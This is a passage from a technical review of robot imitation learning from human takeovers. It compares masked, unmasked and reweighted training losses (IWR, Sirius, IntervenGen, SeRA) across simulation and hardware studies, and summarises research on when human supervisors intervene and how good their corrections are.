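V*, V^π and V^H are the expected total rewards of the best possible policy, the learned policy and the human. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count less, and δ is how much worse the policy's action has to be than the human's before the human is likely to step in. The ε in this bound is again the rate at which the learned policy disagrees with the expert *at the states it visits itself*. The bound can therefore hold for human-gated learning, but a low masked loss doesn't show that ε is small.

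A partial guarantee is still possible if the absence of a takeover shows that the model's action was acceptable. Suppose the supervisor steps in before any action that would reduce performance by more than δ. Every model step left in the record then reduces performance by at most δ. A new policy that copied the human where the human acted, and the old policy everywhere else, would stay within that limit on the recorded states. The masked loss only trains the new policy to copy the human, so the policy can still replace an accepted action with a worse one. With such a prompt supervisor, the theory supports keeping the model steps, or at least using the human's acceptance of them, as Expert Intervention Learning does by turning it into a constraint.

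Real supervisors probably react more slowly. The theory in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) assumes that the chance of an intervention depends only on the current state and action, but the paper's experiments also include supervisors with a reaction delay. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' data, people took over in response to stalled progress, and the policy's actions at takeovers were about as close in quality to the best available action as they were at other times.

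*Learning When to Stop* (2026) proves guarantees for a form of handover in which the learner acts until a stopping rule calls in the expert, who finishes the episode. The "switched regret" covers the whole episode, including the expert's part. The guarantees are therefore useful for a self-driving car with a driver on board, but less informative about masked training, which aims to produce a policy that can work without the human.

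### Recovery without avoidance

Human labels begin at the takeover, so they show how to recover from the situation the human took over in. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, when it would be much better to learn to avoid the situation.

Recovery is still useful. Suppose a car drifts ten times an hour and half of the drifts end in a crash. Good recovery might cut that share to 5%, which would reduce crashes from five an hour to one every two hours. But the car would still drift ten times an hour, with some risk each time.

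A human label can teach a policy to worsen an error instead of avoiding it. At step 7 of the car's eight-step record, the car was 0.4 metres from the centre and already heading back, so the human steered 3° right to straighten it. A car drifting outwards at the same distance should steer left. A policy that observes only the distance cannot tell the two situations apart. If it also observes the heading, it can, but then it has no human label for the outward drift.

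Recovery labels can sometimes teach avoidance indirectly. In the straight-line fit that included the two good model steps, the policy steered 2° left at 0.6 metres, although no recorded action there was to the left. It had interpolated between driving straight at the centre and turning hard at the verge. This works in lane keeping because the right early correction is a milder version of the late one. It won't work if avoidance requires a different kind of action from recovery. For example, a robot that has gripped a cup badly must put it down and try again, but to avoid the bad grip it should have aligned its fingers before closing them.

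Copying recoveries can also teach a policy to perform them when nothing is wrong. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* that this becomes more likely as late corrections make up a larger share of the data. Their system shows the operator the robot's planned path in a headset, so the operator can take over before the robot makes an error. Policies trained on these early corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery motions as policies trained on late ones.

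But taking over later can sometimes produce a better policy. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had a simulated expert take over a drawer task at one of six fixed times and finish the episode. Every policy then trained on the same number of expert actions. The success rate was 42% with immediate takeover and 78% with takeover at step 80. With immediate takeover, much of the expert data covered parts of the task that the policy could already do.

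Zhao and colleagues also tested late takeovers in simulation, where a rule stood in for a human supervisor and called in the expert after a failure signal. In 12 of 15 combinations of task and model, the resulting policy did worse than one trained on the same number of actions from complete expert demonstrations. The rule only roughly imitates a person, and on a physical cable-insertion task, data collected with a human deciding when to take over gave better results than complete demonstrations. Still, the simulations show that late takeovers can cancel the benefit of collecting data in the policy's own states.

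### When expert labels on the policy's own states are worth the cost

Recent theory on interactive imitation is mostly about whether expert labels at the learner's own states are better than more demonstrations. Earlier analyses that only counted wrong actions had favoured interactive methods, so *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) calls it surprising that Foster and colleagues found no general advantage for them.

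*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* gets a different answer by counting the cost in single states, not whole trajectories. For a task of T steps with N interactive labels, the learned policy falls short of the expert by at most about

uT · log B / N

Here u is again the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert acts from then on, and B is the number of policies under consideration. The corresponding bound for N steps of ordinary demonstration is RT · log B / N, where R is the largest possible total reward. If an interactive label costs C times as much as a demonstration step, the interactive method has the better bound as long as C is below R/u, which is 120 when R = 600 and u = 5.

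The result assumes discrete actions and a deterministic expert whose policy is among the B candidates. It also assumes that the algorithm chooses which states to label by sampling from the learner's own runs. The paper notes that a short corrective segment may take less effort than labelling each of its states separately, but leaves the effort of takeovers to future work. An algorithm in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* also has a guarantee, but it needs an expert action at every time step of every round, and most steps in a human-gated record are unlabelled.

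*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* constructs an example that is close to the kind of case interventions handle well. An agent walks along a cliff edge, where any wrong action is fatal. Occasionally it is moved at random onto a safe slope. A wrong action on the slope takes it to a rest area, where it stays for the rest of the episode unless it has learned how to leave. The expert never enters the rest area, so demonstrations never show the way out.

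In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, behaviour cloning did badly even when its data covered 80% of the slope, because the agent kept getting trapped. The theorem shows that enough demonstrations to cover the edge, plus a small fixed number of interactive labels, can produce a policy as good as the expert's. The labels teach the agent to leave the rest area, so it doesn't have to learn the right action everywhere on the slope.

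A person who took over whenever the agent was stuck would supply the same missing label, and a masked loss would use it. On the slope, learning to recover from mistakes without learning to avoid them is good enough, because a mistake does little harm. It would be useless on the cliff edge, where no one can recover from a fall. In the theorem, a small u makes interaction worthwhile, and it also makes it acceptable to learn only from what happens after the takeover.

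### A policy's own actions as evidence

The arguments so far apply to a policy whose input describes the current state. A policy with memory also takes its own past actions as input, and masking them out of the loss does not remove them from that input. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains how these actions can mislead the policy.

Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, without being told where the prize was, learns that each box gets opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. It makes this error because it treats its own random choice as evidence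 of where the prize is, as the expert's choice was in the recordings.

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions in the causal sense, which is unrelated to human takeovers. An action that someone sets from outside the system carries no information about its causes. In Judea Pearl's notation, if θ is the hidden location of the prize and a is the model's choice of box, P(θ | a) becomes P(θ | do(a)), which here equals P(θ). The model therefore learns nothing about the prize's location from its own choice, but it may still learn from what it finds in the box.

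The error can persist despite contrary evidence. In a second example, the best of five slot-machine arms pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A noisy expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. That result should divide the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other arm, by three. But if the model reads its own pull as the expert's, the pull also multiplies those odds by six, so a failed pull doubles them. In one of Ortega and colleagues' runs, a model with this error pulled a bad arm 19 times out of 20 and won five times. Two of the three runs with this error settled on a wrong arm, while all three runs in which the model treated its actions as interventions found the best one.

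A robot can have the same problem if it has to infer something the demonstrator knew, such as which of two similar parts to pick up. If it reaches for the left one by chance, it may then treat its own movement as evidence that the left part is the correct one, and continue. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem is small when the observations already reveal the answer. It should therefore matter less for lane keeping than for a task with an ambiguous goal.

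Ortega and colleagues also show how to train a policy without this error, using a method they call counterfactual teaching. The agent acts, and its action goes into the history. The expert, who knows θ, then says what they would have done, and the loss applies only to the expert's answer. They prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained this way learns the expert's action distribution given do(its own past actions) and the observations. Demonstrations alone cannot provide this training, because once the agent's choice differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer matches the agent's history.

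The first human step after a takeover has almost the same form, with the model's own actions in the input and the expert's action as the target. This is a good theoretical reason to mask model steps in the loss but keep them in the history. Unmasked training would teach the policy to predict its own actions from its earlier ones. Ortega and colleagues similarly argue that if a language model's output goes back into its training data, relearning from it only confirms the model's biases.

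Masked intervention data still differ from counterfactual teaching in two ways. First, the expert in counterfactual teaching gives an action at every step, while a supervisor does so only after deciding to take over, so the hidden-pedestrian problem remains. Second, as an intervention continues, the human's actions fill the policy's history, and those actions are evidence of what the human knows. If the policy reads the last three actions, the history contains only human actions at 57 of the 60 steps in a long intervention. The policy may learn from these steps that it is safe to continue the most recent actions, which will be its own rather than the human's when it runs alone.

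Ortega and colleagues suggest treating an action and its intervened version as different symbols. For a robot, this could mean marking each past action with who chose it. The mark would stop the policy from treating its own actions as the human's, but it would make those 57 histories unlike any the policy sees when it runs alone. The first few human steps, which some teams discard, would then be the most relevant.

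An abstract on the website of MATS, an AI safety research programme, describes a related problem called predictor-policy incoherence. A model that generates a series of actions also implicitly predicts what kind of policy produced them, and that prediction can affect its next action. After a series of clumsy actions, the model may predict a clumsy policy and so act clumsily again. If this happens in robot policies, using the pre-intervention steps as targets would do harm, because the policy would learn to follow bad actions with more bad actions. Using them as inputs to the first human steps would help, because the policy would learn to follow bad actions with a good one.

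## Simulation experiments comparing masked, unmasked and reweighted training

Masking removes the old policy's mistakes from the training targets, but it also removes what the policy did well. Theory alone can't settle whether the benefit outweighs the harm, and Kelly and colleagues didn't test this. Later researchers did, mostly in simulators, where they could easily run a policy hundreds of times. The first results, from 2020 and 2023, favoured keeping the model's steps at a reduced weight, but two studies from late 2026 favoured masking.

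### Intervention Weighted Regression

In 2020, Mandlekar and colleagues compared masked training with an alternative they called Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR). They attributed changes in behaviour between rounds to the mask, and designed IWR to limit those changes by keeping every step. IWR draws half of each training batch from the human's interventions and half from everything else.

They justify this by treating the human and the training procedure as two halves of expectation-maximisation. Let τ be a whole run, R(τ) its total discounted reward, p_π(τ) the probability that policy π produces it, and q(τ) its share of the training data. The quantity to increase is a lower bound on the logarithm of the policy's expected reward:

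J(π, q) = E_q[log R(τ) + log p_π(τ) − log q(τ)]

Each round then has two steps:

1. The policy stays fixed and the human improves the data by intervening. The best q maximises E_q[log R(τ)] − KL(q ‖ p_π). Interventions raise the first term, and the divergence penalises data that look unlike the policy's own runs.
2. The data stay fixed and the policy retrains. Only log p_π(τ) depends on the policy, and maximising it amounts to behaviour cloning on the data in q.

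Masking corresponds to a q that contains only human steps, which may be far from anything the policy does on its own. The derivation is therefore a reason to keep the model's steps, but it doesn't determine their weight. Mandlekar and colleagues chose an equal split because it worked well across their datasets without tuning. The derivation is also about whole runs, while the weights apply to single steps. A model step just before a takeover gets the same weight as any other model step.

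The experiments used a simulated robot arm. In the threading task, the arm picks up a wooden rod and inserts it into a ring. The ring moves easily if the rod hits it. In the coffee task, the arm picks up a pod, inserts it into a coffee machine and closes the lid. Both tasks have what the paper calls bottlenecks, where only a precise sequence of actions works, and the authors expected people to take over mostly near the bottlenecks. One operator collected the threading data and three collected the coffee data.

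Each operator started with 30 demonstrations and then did three rounds of interventions per method. A round ended when the new human steps numbered about a third of the steps in the demonstrations. The policies were small recurrent networks that received exact object positions instead of camera images. Their success rates, in per cent, were:

| Training | Threading, round 1 | Threading, round 2 | Threading, round 3 | Coffee, round 1 | Coffee, round 2 | Coffee, round 3 |
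|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 57.3 | 62.7 | 75.3 | 70.2 | 71.1 | 69.6 |
| Unmasked | 76.0 | 72.0 | 74.7 | not run | not run | not run |
| IWR | 84.0 | 90.7 | 87.3 | 79.6 | 79.5 | 87.5 |

The first policies, cloned from the 30 demonstrations, succeeded 58.0% of the time on threading and 52.0% on coffee. Collecting the same amount of human data as further demonstrations instead of interventions raised these rates to 76.7% and 64.9%. On threading, interventions were therefore no better than ordinary demonstrations unless the loss reweighted them.

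Masked and unmasked training ended with equal results on threading. Unmasked training gained 18 points in the first round and then stopped improving, while masked training gained nothing at first but caught up by the third round. A plausible explanation is that the model's own steps fill gaps in the human data while it is scarce, but later limit the policy's improvement as steps from several old policies accumulate.

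### Separating the loss from the data

These results mix two effects. A policy that is better after the first round reaches different states in the second, so each method trained on different data. Mandlekar and colleagues therefore took the final threading dataset collected under each method and trained all three methods on it:

| Training | Data collected with masked training | Data collected with unmasked training | Data collected with IWR |
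|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 75.3 | 72.0 | 81.3 |
| Unmasked | 80.0 | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| IWR | 87.3 | 84.7 | 87.3 |

Within a column, only the loss differs. IWR beat masked training by 6 to 13 points on every dataset, and even unmasked training beat masked training by 3 to 5 points. The data also mattered, as masked training did 6 points better on IWR's data than on its own. On the coffee task, nearly all of the gap between IWR and masked training came from the loss. IWR reached 85.6% on the data from masked training, while masked training reached 71.6% on IWR's data.

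IWR's success in the final round does not seem to come from the extra weight on interventions. After three rounds, there were about as many intervention steps as demonstration steps, so interventions made up about half of the masked loss, and they also make up half of IWR's loss. In *BlenDAgger*, which still used IWR in 2026 to train diffusion policies in a simulated kitchen, the other half contained the original demonstrations and the model's steps. If Mandlekar and colleagues did the same, both methods gave interventions about the same weight at the end, and the difference was that IWR replaced some of the demonstration steps with model steps. That would be fairly direct evidence that the model's steps were useful.

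The evidence is thin. Each figure averages three training runs per dataset, and the masked threading policies varied by about 8 points between runs. Each run's score is the success rate of its best checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy from some point in training) over 50 attempts. If ten checkpoints all had a true success rate of 75%, the best would score about 84% on average. This selection inflates every method's score, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the absolute numbers, but it inflates scores more for methods whose checkpoints vary more.

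Mandlekar and colleagues trained for a fixed number of epochs in each round but don't report whether training restarted from fresh weights. This affects how to interpret the result, because a masked policy trained from fresh weights would have had only 30 demonstrations to learn ordinary behaviour from.

### Sirius and the steps before a takeover

IWR gives a model step from a smooth stretch and one from just before a takeover the same weight. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, separated the two in a system called Sirius. It sorts recorded steps into four classes: demonstrations, interventions, pre-intervention steps and other model steps. A step in class c has the weight

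w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

where P(c) is the class's share of the recorded steps and P*(c) is the share it should have in the loss. Interventions get half of the loss, pre-intervention steps get none, demonstrations keep their natural share, and other model steps get what is left. For an invented dataset of 10,000 steps, this gives:

| Class | Steps | P(c) | P*(c) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
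| Interventions | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Pre-intervention steps | 600 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Other model steps | 5,400 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

Sirius therefore masks some of the model's steps and downweights the rest. If demonstrations make up at least half of the data, the remaining model steps also get zero weight, and Sirius becomes masked training with extra weight on interventions.

The pre-intervention class covers the 15 steps before each takeover, about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time. Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, fitting a square nut over a peg and hanging a wrench on a hook, and on two physical ones. The policies worked from camera images and were trained from scratch in every round. They report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on hardware than the best earlier methods they tried, which included IWR. Unmasked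 training on the data Sirius collected did poorly, which they attribute to copying the robot's bad actions.

To find out which classes mattered, they retrained on the first round of simulated data, each time treating one class as ordinary model steps. Success fell when the demonstrations, the interventions or the pre-intervention steps lost their special weight. On the physical robot they compared only whole methods, training each one once and running 32 trials of its most promising checkpoint. A single operator supplied all the interventions for each task, so the 15-step window may suit that person's reactions better than other people's.

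Sirius had no separate masked baseline, but another of the simulated tests came close to one. Liu and colleagues varied the interventions' share of the loss from its natural size up to the point where the model's own steps had no weight. Success peaked at a share of 50% and was lower at the maximum. This may not count against masking in general, because the maximum is an unusual form of masking. In the invented dataset, it would be 70% interventions and 30% demonstrations, whereas pooling all human steps, as HG-DAgger does, would give 25% and 75%. Liu and colleagues suspect that too many interventions reduce the diversity of the training data, which is much less of a concern when the masked loss is mostly demonstrations.

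Another result suggests that training may not require many of the policy's own steps. By the third round, the simulated nut task had produced more than 3,000 runs and the wrench task more than 1,600. Liu and colleagues kept only 500 for each, discarding the runs with the fewest interventions first, so the discarded runs must have consisted largely of model steps. Policies trained on the remaining runs were as good as or better than policies trained on all of them, and they reached a 90% success rate in half the training time.

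Zero may not be the right weight for every step in the window before a takeover. In a highway-driving simulation, *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) tested a method that marks states before a takeover as bad. Marking all of the last 30 steps as bad worked poorly, and the paper infers that the window contained steps of mixed quality. A zero weight would ignore the good steps instead of penalising them. On a physical book-flipping task, *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) found that sampling more heavily around the start of a correction brought in mostly bad examples and lowered success. Sampling heavily only after the correction had begun worked better.

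### Making more interventions from a few

The mask's other weakness is that a few human interventions cover only a few of the policy's possible mistakes. *IntervenGen* (Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by generating new interventions automatically. In the main tests, the robot had a wrong estimate of where an object was, as it might with a noisy sensor. It reached for the wrong place, bumped into something, and had to find the right place from there.

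Starting from ten human interventions, the system repeats these steps:

1. Put the object in a new position and give the policy a new, wrong estimate of it.
2. Run the policy until a contact shows that it has made its mistake.
3. Pick one of the human recoveries at random, and shift and rotate its path so that the arm moves relative to the object as it did originally.
4. Move the arm in a straight line to the start of that path and replay the path.
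5. If the task succeeds, keep the recovery and discard the policy's steps before it.

The last step makes this a masked method. The policy's actions determine which mistakes the data cover, but they never become training targets. Hoque and colleagues trained each new policy on 1,000 such recoveries together with 1,000 ordinary demonstrations, which they had also generated automatically, from ten human ones. The success rates in per cent were:

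| Added to the original demonstrations | Nut insertion | Two-piece assembly | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Ten human interventions | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| The same ten, with more weight | 50 | 16 | 6 |
| 1,000 recoveries from the ten recorded mistakes | 86 | 52 | 42 |
| 1,000 recoveries from newly generated mistakes | 98 | 70 | 80 |

Reweighting made much less difference than coverage. Giving the ten interventions as much total weight as the demonstrations helped on two tasks but not on the coffee task, where the success rates of 6% and 10% represent three and five successes in 50 trials. Letting the policy make new mistakes added between 12 and 38 points, even with the number of recoveries held at 1,000.

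Generated interventions were less effective than the same number of human ones, but they took almost no human time. On two-piece assembly, 100 human interventions gave 46% success and 100 generated ones gave 24%. Success rose to 70% with 1,000 generated interventions and 88% with 5,000, all generated from the same ten human interventions. Collecting those ten took 3.6 minutes, compared with 29.9 minutes for 100.

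Generating the data requires rigid objects whose positions are known accurately. The policy also receives extra information after contact, which in the main experiments was the object's true position. When the policy received only partial information, such as where the contact occurred, success fell by 4 to 8 points.

These tasks suit a masked loss unusually well. The robot could not know beforehand that its estimate was wrong, so training could teach it to recover from the first bump but not to avoid it. The 1,000 demonstrations also covered ordinary behaviour thoroughly. Hoque and colleagues did not test whether adding the policy's own steps would have improved the results further, but at 98% on nut insertion there was little room for improvement.

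### Later comparisons with small policies

The IWR results shaped how the field describes the two methods. According to the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), HG-DAgger learns how to recover from errors but not how to stay within the target area, and IWR addresses this by storing all the data. This criticism is somewhat unfair, because HG-DAgger also trains on full demonstrations, which show the policy how to stay on course. It is fair when demonstrations are few or cover different states from the ones the policy reaches.

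Several papers on simulated driving also found that IWR did better. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) reports that in the CARLA simulator, cars trained with IWR reached their destination in 60% of tests, compared with 47% for HG-DAgger, although IWR used less human data. In *HAIM-DRL* (2024), only IWR achieved an acceptable success rate.

Both *HAIM-DRL* and *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) attribute IWR's advantage to the extra weight on human interventions, not to the model's steps. The 2022 paper's test setup makes this plausible. The policies first trained on 30,000 steps of human driving, and each later round added 5,000 steps, only some of them human. Even if every new step in the first round had been human, interventions would have made up only a seventh of HG-DAgger's data, whereas IWR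 gave them half of the loss.

So the driving comparisons changed two things at once, and a masked loss with upweighted interventions might have done as well as IWR. The papers don't report that comparison. They used the two methods as baselines for new algorithms, which didn't require explaining why one baseline beat the other.

Without demonstrations, a masked policy can rely only on its starting weights in ordinary states. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) tested this case by starting each method from a weak policy and giving it only the runs with interventions. HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius all tied with the paper's own method on a simulated moon-landing game, but all three did worse than it on three robot-arm tasks. Adding expert demonstrations improved the imitation methods on a drawer-opening task. The model's own steps apparently did not replace good demonstrations, perhaps because a weak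 policy's steps are poor examples.

### Diffusion policies and a vision-language-action model

Ai and colleagues ran one of the most informative recent comparisons in 2026. In one simulated task, a mobile robot controlled by a pretrained vision-language-action model opened a fridge and picked up a radio. In the other, a robot arm controlled by a diffusion policy picked up and placed strawberries. A person decided when to take over, but a motion planner generated the corrections. Each method collected 25 new runs per round with its own policy, and every policy restarted from the same initial weights. The success rates in per cent were:

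| Training | Fridge, round 1 | Fridge, round 2 | Fridge, round 3 | Fridge, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 51.6 | 72.4 | 82.0 | 90.0 |
| Unmasked | 70.8 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 88.0 |
| Sirius weights | 54.8 | 68.4 | 70.4 | 71.6 |

| Training | Strawberries, round 1 | Strawberries, round 2 | Strawberries, round 3 | Strawberries, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 75.6 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 92.8 |
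| Unmasked | 0.4 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 10.8 |
| Sirius weights | 70.8 | 78.8 | 37.6 | 78.8 |

Masked training finished best on both tasks, though it led unmasked training by only two points on the fridge task. As in Mandlekar and colleagues' threading results, unmasked training was about 19 points ahead on the fridge task after the first round, but masked training had caught up by the last. Unmasked training might therefore be the better choice for an engineer who can collect only one small round of interventions rather than four.

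The strawberry results are much harder to explain. Before any interventions, the policy succeeded 53.2% of the time. Copying that policy's steps should pull a new policy back towards that level, not down to 0.4%. Ai and colleagues suggest that the new policy learned poor behaviour from those steps. One possible explanation is that the arm often hovers in place before a takeover, which would fill the data with steps of almost no movement, and a policy that copies them may stop and never resume moving. The paper doesn't test this.

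Ai and colleagues also gathered 100 runs in a single batch with the starting policy, so a badly trained policy could not go on to collect more bad data. Unmasked training still failed on strawberries, reaching 14.8%, compared with 89.2% for masked training and 76.0% for Sirius weights. On the fridge task, masked training reached 80.0%, Sirius weights 73.2% and unmasked training 79.2%.

Ai and colleagues tested the last checkpoint, which avoids the inflated score that comes from reporting the best one. They ran five sets of 50 attempts, but the sets differ only in their test conditions, so they don't measure how much the result would change if the same policy were trained again.

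*Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) covered more tasks, with five simulated manipulation problems and three random seeds for each. All the policies were diffusion policies that predict chunks of 16 actions. The supervisor was a program with an optimal policy. It compared the robot's action with its own, less often as training went on, and took over for 32 steps when the two differed by more than a set amount.

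The simplest baseline, SDP, learns only from chunks in which every action came from the teacher. It doesn't demand an exact match. It accepts actions within a small distance of the teacher's, and that distance is a tenth of the gap between the teacher's action and what the policy would have done. A second version, StepMask, also uses chunks that begin under the teacher's control and end under the robot's, but removes the robot's part from the loss. These are the success rates when every method trained on the same data:

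| Training | PushT | PickCan | Square | TwoArmLift | ThreePiece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDP | 86.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 87.6 | 93.3 |
| StepMask | 87.5 | 99.8 | 93.3 | 96.5 | 97.1 |
| IWR | 52.1 | 95.6 | 76.0 | 94.8 | 80.2 |
| Sirius weights | 49.4 | 95.9 | 81.3 | 95.6 | 78.1 |

IWR and Sirius beat SDP only on TwoArmLift, where two arms lift an object together. But IWR and Sirius also used the partly human chunks that SDP throws away, and StepMask, which uses those chunks too, did slightly better than either. When each method collected its own data, StepMask beat both on all five tasks. The apparent benefit of training on the model's actions in TwoArmLift may therefore have come from the extra human actions at the ends of interventions.

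Li and colleagues describe their version of IWR as imitating all of the robot's autonomous steps and don't mention the original half-and-half sampling, so it may have been closer to unmasked training.

### New labels for old states

The states the model visited can still be useful even if its actions make poor targets. Li and colleagues' main contribution, a method called SeRA, keeps those states and replaces the actions. Later versions of the policy, which have learned from more corrections, predict actions for the old states. If at least ten predictions are available and agree closely enough, the latest one becomes the new label.

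This raised success on shared data to 92.0% on PushT and 96.3% on Square, with smaller gains over StepMask on the other tasks that were not already near 100%. Most gains were modest because StepMask already did well. The largest was on PushT, where success rose from 71.0% to 79.8% when the methods collected their own data.

The new labels can also be wrong, and several versions of the policy can share the same error. SeRA therefore accepts any action that is no further from the new label than the old action was. When Li and colleagues trained on the new labels as exact targets instead, success on PickCan fell from 99.8% to 11.9% with shared data. When they kept the tolerance but dropped the agreement test, success on ThreePiece fell from 98.9% to 9.5%. A policy can therefore improve on its old actions without new human labels, but if either safeguard is missing, training on the new labels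 can be far worse than leaving those states out.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The most obvious change since 2020 is the type of policy. Mandlekar and colleagues used small recurrent networks, while the studies that favour masking used diffusion policies and a vision-language-action model. Diffusion policies don't have to average a mistake with its correction, but it isn't obvious that this should make training on the model's own steps more harmful. Liu and colleagues' recurrent policies could also represent several options.

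The corrections also came from different sources: people in the IWR and Sirius experiments, a motion planner in Ai and colleagues' experiments, and an optimal policy in Li and colleagues'. Masked training copies the supervisor's errors in full, so it stands to benefit most from a supervisor who makes none. Li and colleagues' program also reacted to bad actions directly instead of waiting for their consequences, so the masked data should have contained more examples of avoiding those consequences than human takeovers usually provide.

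The age of the model's steps may matter too. Li and colleagues began their shared-data comparison from a policy that had already trained on all the corrections for 150 rounds. The recorded model steps came from earlier and often worse policies, so imitating them could undo progress. In the first round of an ordinary project, the steps come from the current policy, so imitating them is less risky.

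Trials with human corrections on physical robots have had mixed results. On a tomato-picking task, Li and colleagues found that StepMask succeeded in 12 of 20 trials and SDP in 8, while IWR did worst of all the methods. But *Pixel-UMI* (2026) reports average task progress of 79.77% for folding a box and hanging up a jacket after two rounds of training on complete corrected runs, compared with 69.77% for training on the interventions only.

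*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) found that a mixture of whole episodes and interventions worked better than either alone for folding a cardboard box. One reason was the recording setup, not who chose the actions. The team had recorded its original data inside a cage and the interventions outside it, so a policy trained on interventions alone could use the missing cage as a cue instead of the state of the box.

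## Studies of when people intervene and how good their corrections are

The supervisor in Li and colleagues' simulations was a program with an optimal policy, and masked training did well. Real supervisors may take over late and make poor corrections, and either problem could hurt training with a masked loss.

### What makes people take over

Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people with experience controlling robots remotely as they supervised a simulated robot arm on three manipulation tasks. The 24 runs contain about 200,000 steps, about 40,000 of them taken by the human. During these runs, the robot was learning by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a reward for completing the task).

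To judge both the robot and the people, the researchers trained a reference policy and two value functions for each task. V\*(s) estimates the reward that the reference policy will earn from state s. Q\*(s, a) estimates that reward if the next action is a. The reward comes only at the goal and shrinks by a discount factor γ with every step, so both values are higher when fewer steps remain.

Two comparisons support the finding that people react to stalled progress rather than to single bad actions. The ratio of the robot's action value to the best action's value was nearly the same at takeovers as at other times. But recent progress, V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₋ₖ), was lower before takeovers than at other times for every participant.

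The first comparison is weaker than it looks. With γ = 0.99, an action that wastes two steps lowers the value by only 2%. The ratio therefore stays near 1 even when the robot moves the wrong way, unless the action does lasting damage, such as dropping the object. A test on data held back from the fitting gives better evidence. Precision in this table is the share of predicted interventions that really happened, and recall is the share of real interventions that the rule predicted:

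| Rule for predicting an intervention | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Quality of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Recent progress was the best predictor of when people intervened, but more than four in five of its predictions were wrong. The fitted rule measures progress over the last nine steps and has a threshold of −0.158. Because the threshold is negative, the rule predicts an intervention when the robot has lost progress, but not when it has only stood still.

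The paper also describes participants as intervening when they judged the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the instructions they were given used similar words, that would explain part of the result.

Studies of robots exploring unknown spaces found that similar cues prompted people to intervene. Participants in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) mostly intervened when the robot stopped, slowed down or returned to places it had already explored.

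Experience affects how long people wait before intervening. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people the same four recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Participants could intervene once in each recording by choosing a place for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much ground the robot covered.

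The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants, usually because the robot had visibly stopped or was close to an obstacle. More experienced people gave it time to free itself. The robot covered more ground after interventions by more experienced people than alone, but novices' interventions made no significant difference to the distance. In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better alone than with human help. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10 and experienced participants averaged 6.8.

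Choosing a destination is a much simpler intervention than steering a robot arm. The statistical analysis also appears to treat each person's four interventions as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. Still, the results suggest that earlier takeovers aren't always better. If the robot would have recovered by itself, a takeover adds human steps that the next policy may not need. Training with a masked loss will teach the policy to copy those steps even if they are worse than what the robot would have done.

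### How good the corrections are

Teegavarapu and colleagues measured the quality of an action by how much longer it makes the task. If action a leads to the goal in n(s, a) steps, then Q\*(s, a) is proportional to γ raised to the power n(s, a), and a logarithm recovers the number of steps. The score is

n(s, a) / n(s, a\*)

where a\* is the reference policy's action. If the goal is 20 steps away after the best action and 30 after the human's, the human's action scores 1.5. A score of 1 is optimal.

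Human actions during interventions had a mean score of 3.16, compared with 1.91 for ordinary human demonstrations. So people were worse at correcting the robot than at doing the task from the start, perhaps because they had to begin from an awkward position they hadn't chosen.

A few clumsy actions near the goal can raise these averages a lot, because one wasted step gives a score of 2 when the goal is one step away but only 1.02 when it is 50 steps away. The score also depends on a learned reference policy, which may undervalue a good strategy it never learned.

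A second measure scores each intervention as a whole by dividing the reduction in steps to the goal by the intervention's length. A score of 1 means the person progressed as fast as the reference policy. The score was below 1 in 83.0% of interventions and negative in 30.1%, where the robot ended further from the goal than it was at the takeover.

The most relevant comparison for masked training is between the human's action and the one the robot would have taken in the same state. The human's action had the higher value in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. For the participant at 51.8%, a masked loss would replace the robot's action with a better one in only slightly more than half of corrections.

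Human actions also tended to have lower values than those of the final trained policy, even though people and policy both succeeded about 70–80% of the time. Teegavarapu and colleagues think the two often used different strategies. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left while the policy grasps it from the right. Both grasps can work, but a policy that learns from both and averages them may reach for the middle. People can't see the policy's whole strategy, so they can't easily make their corrections fit it.

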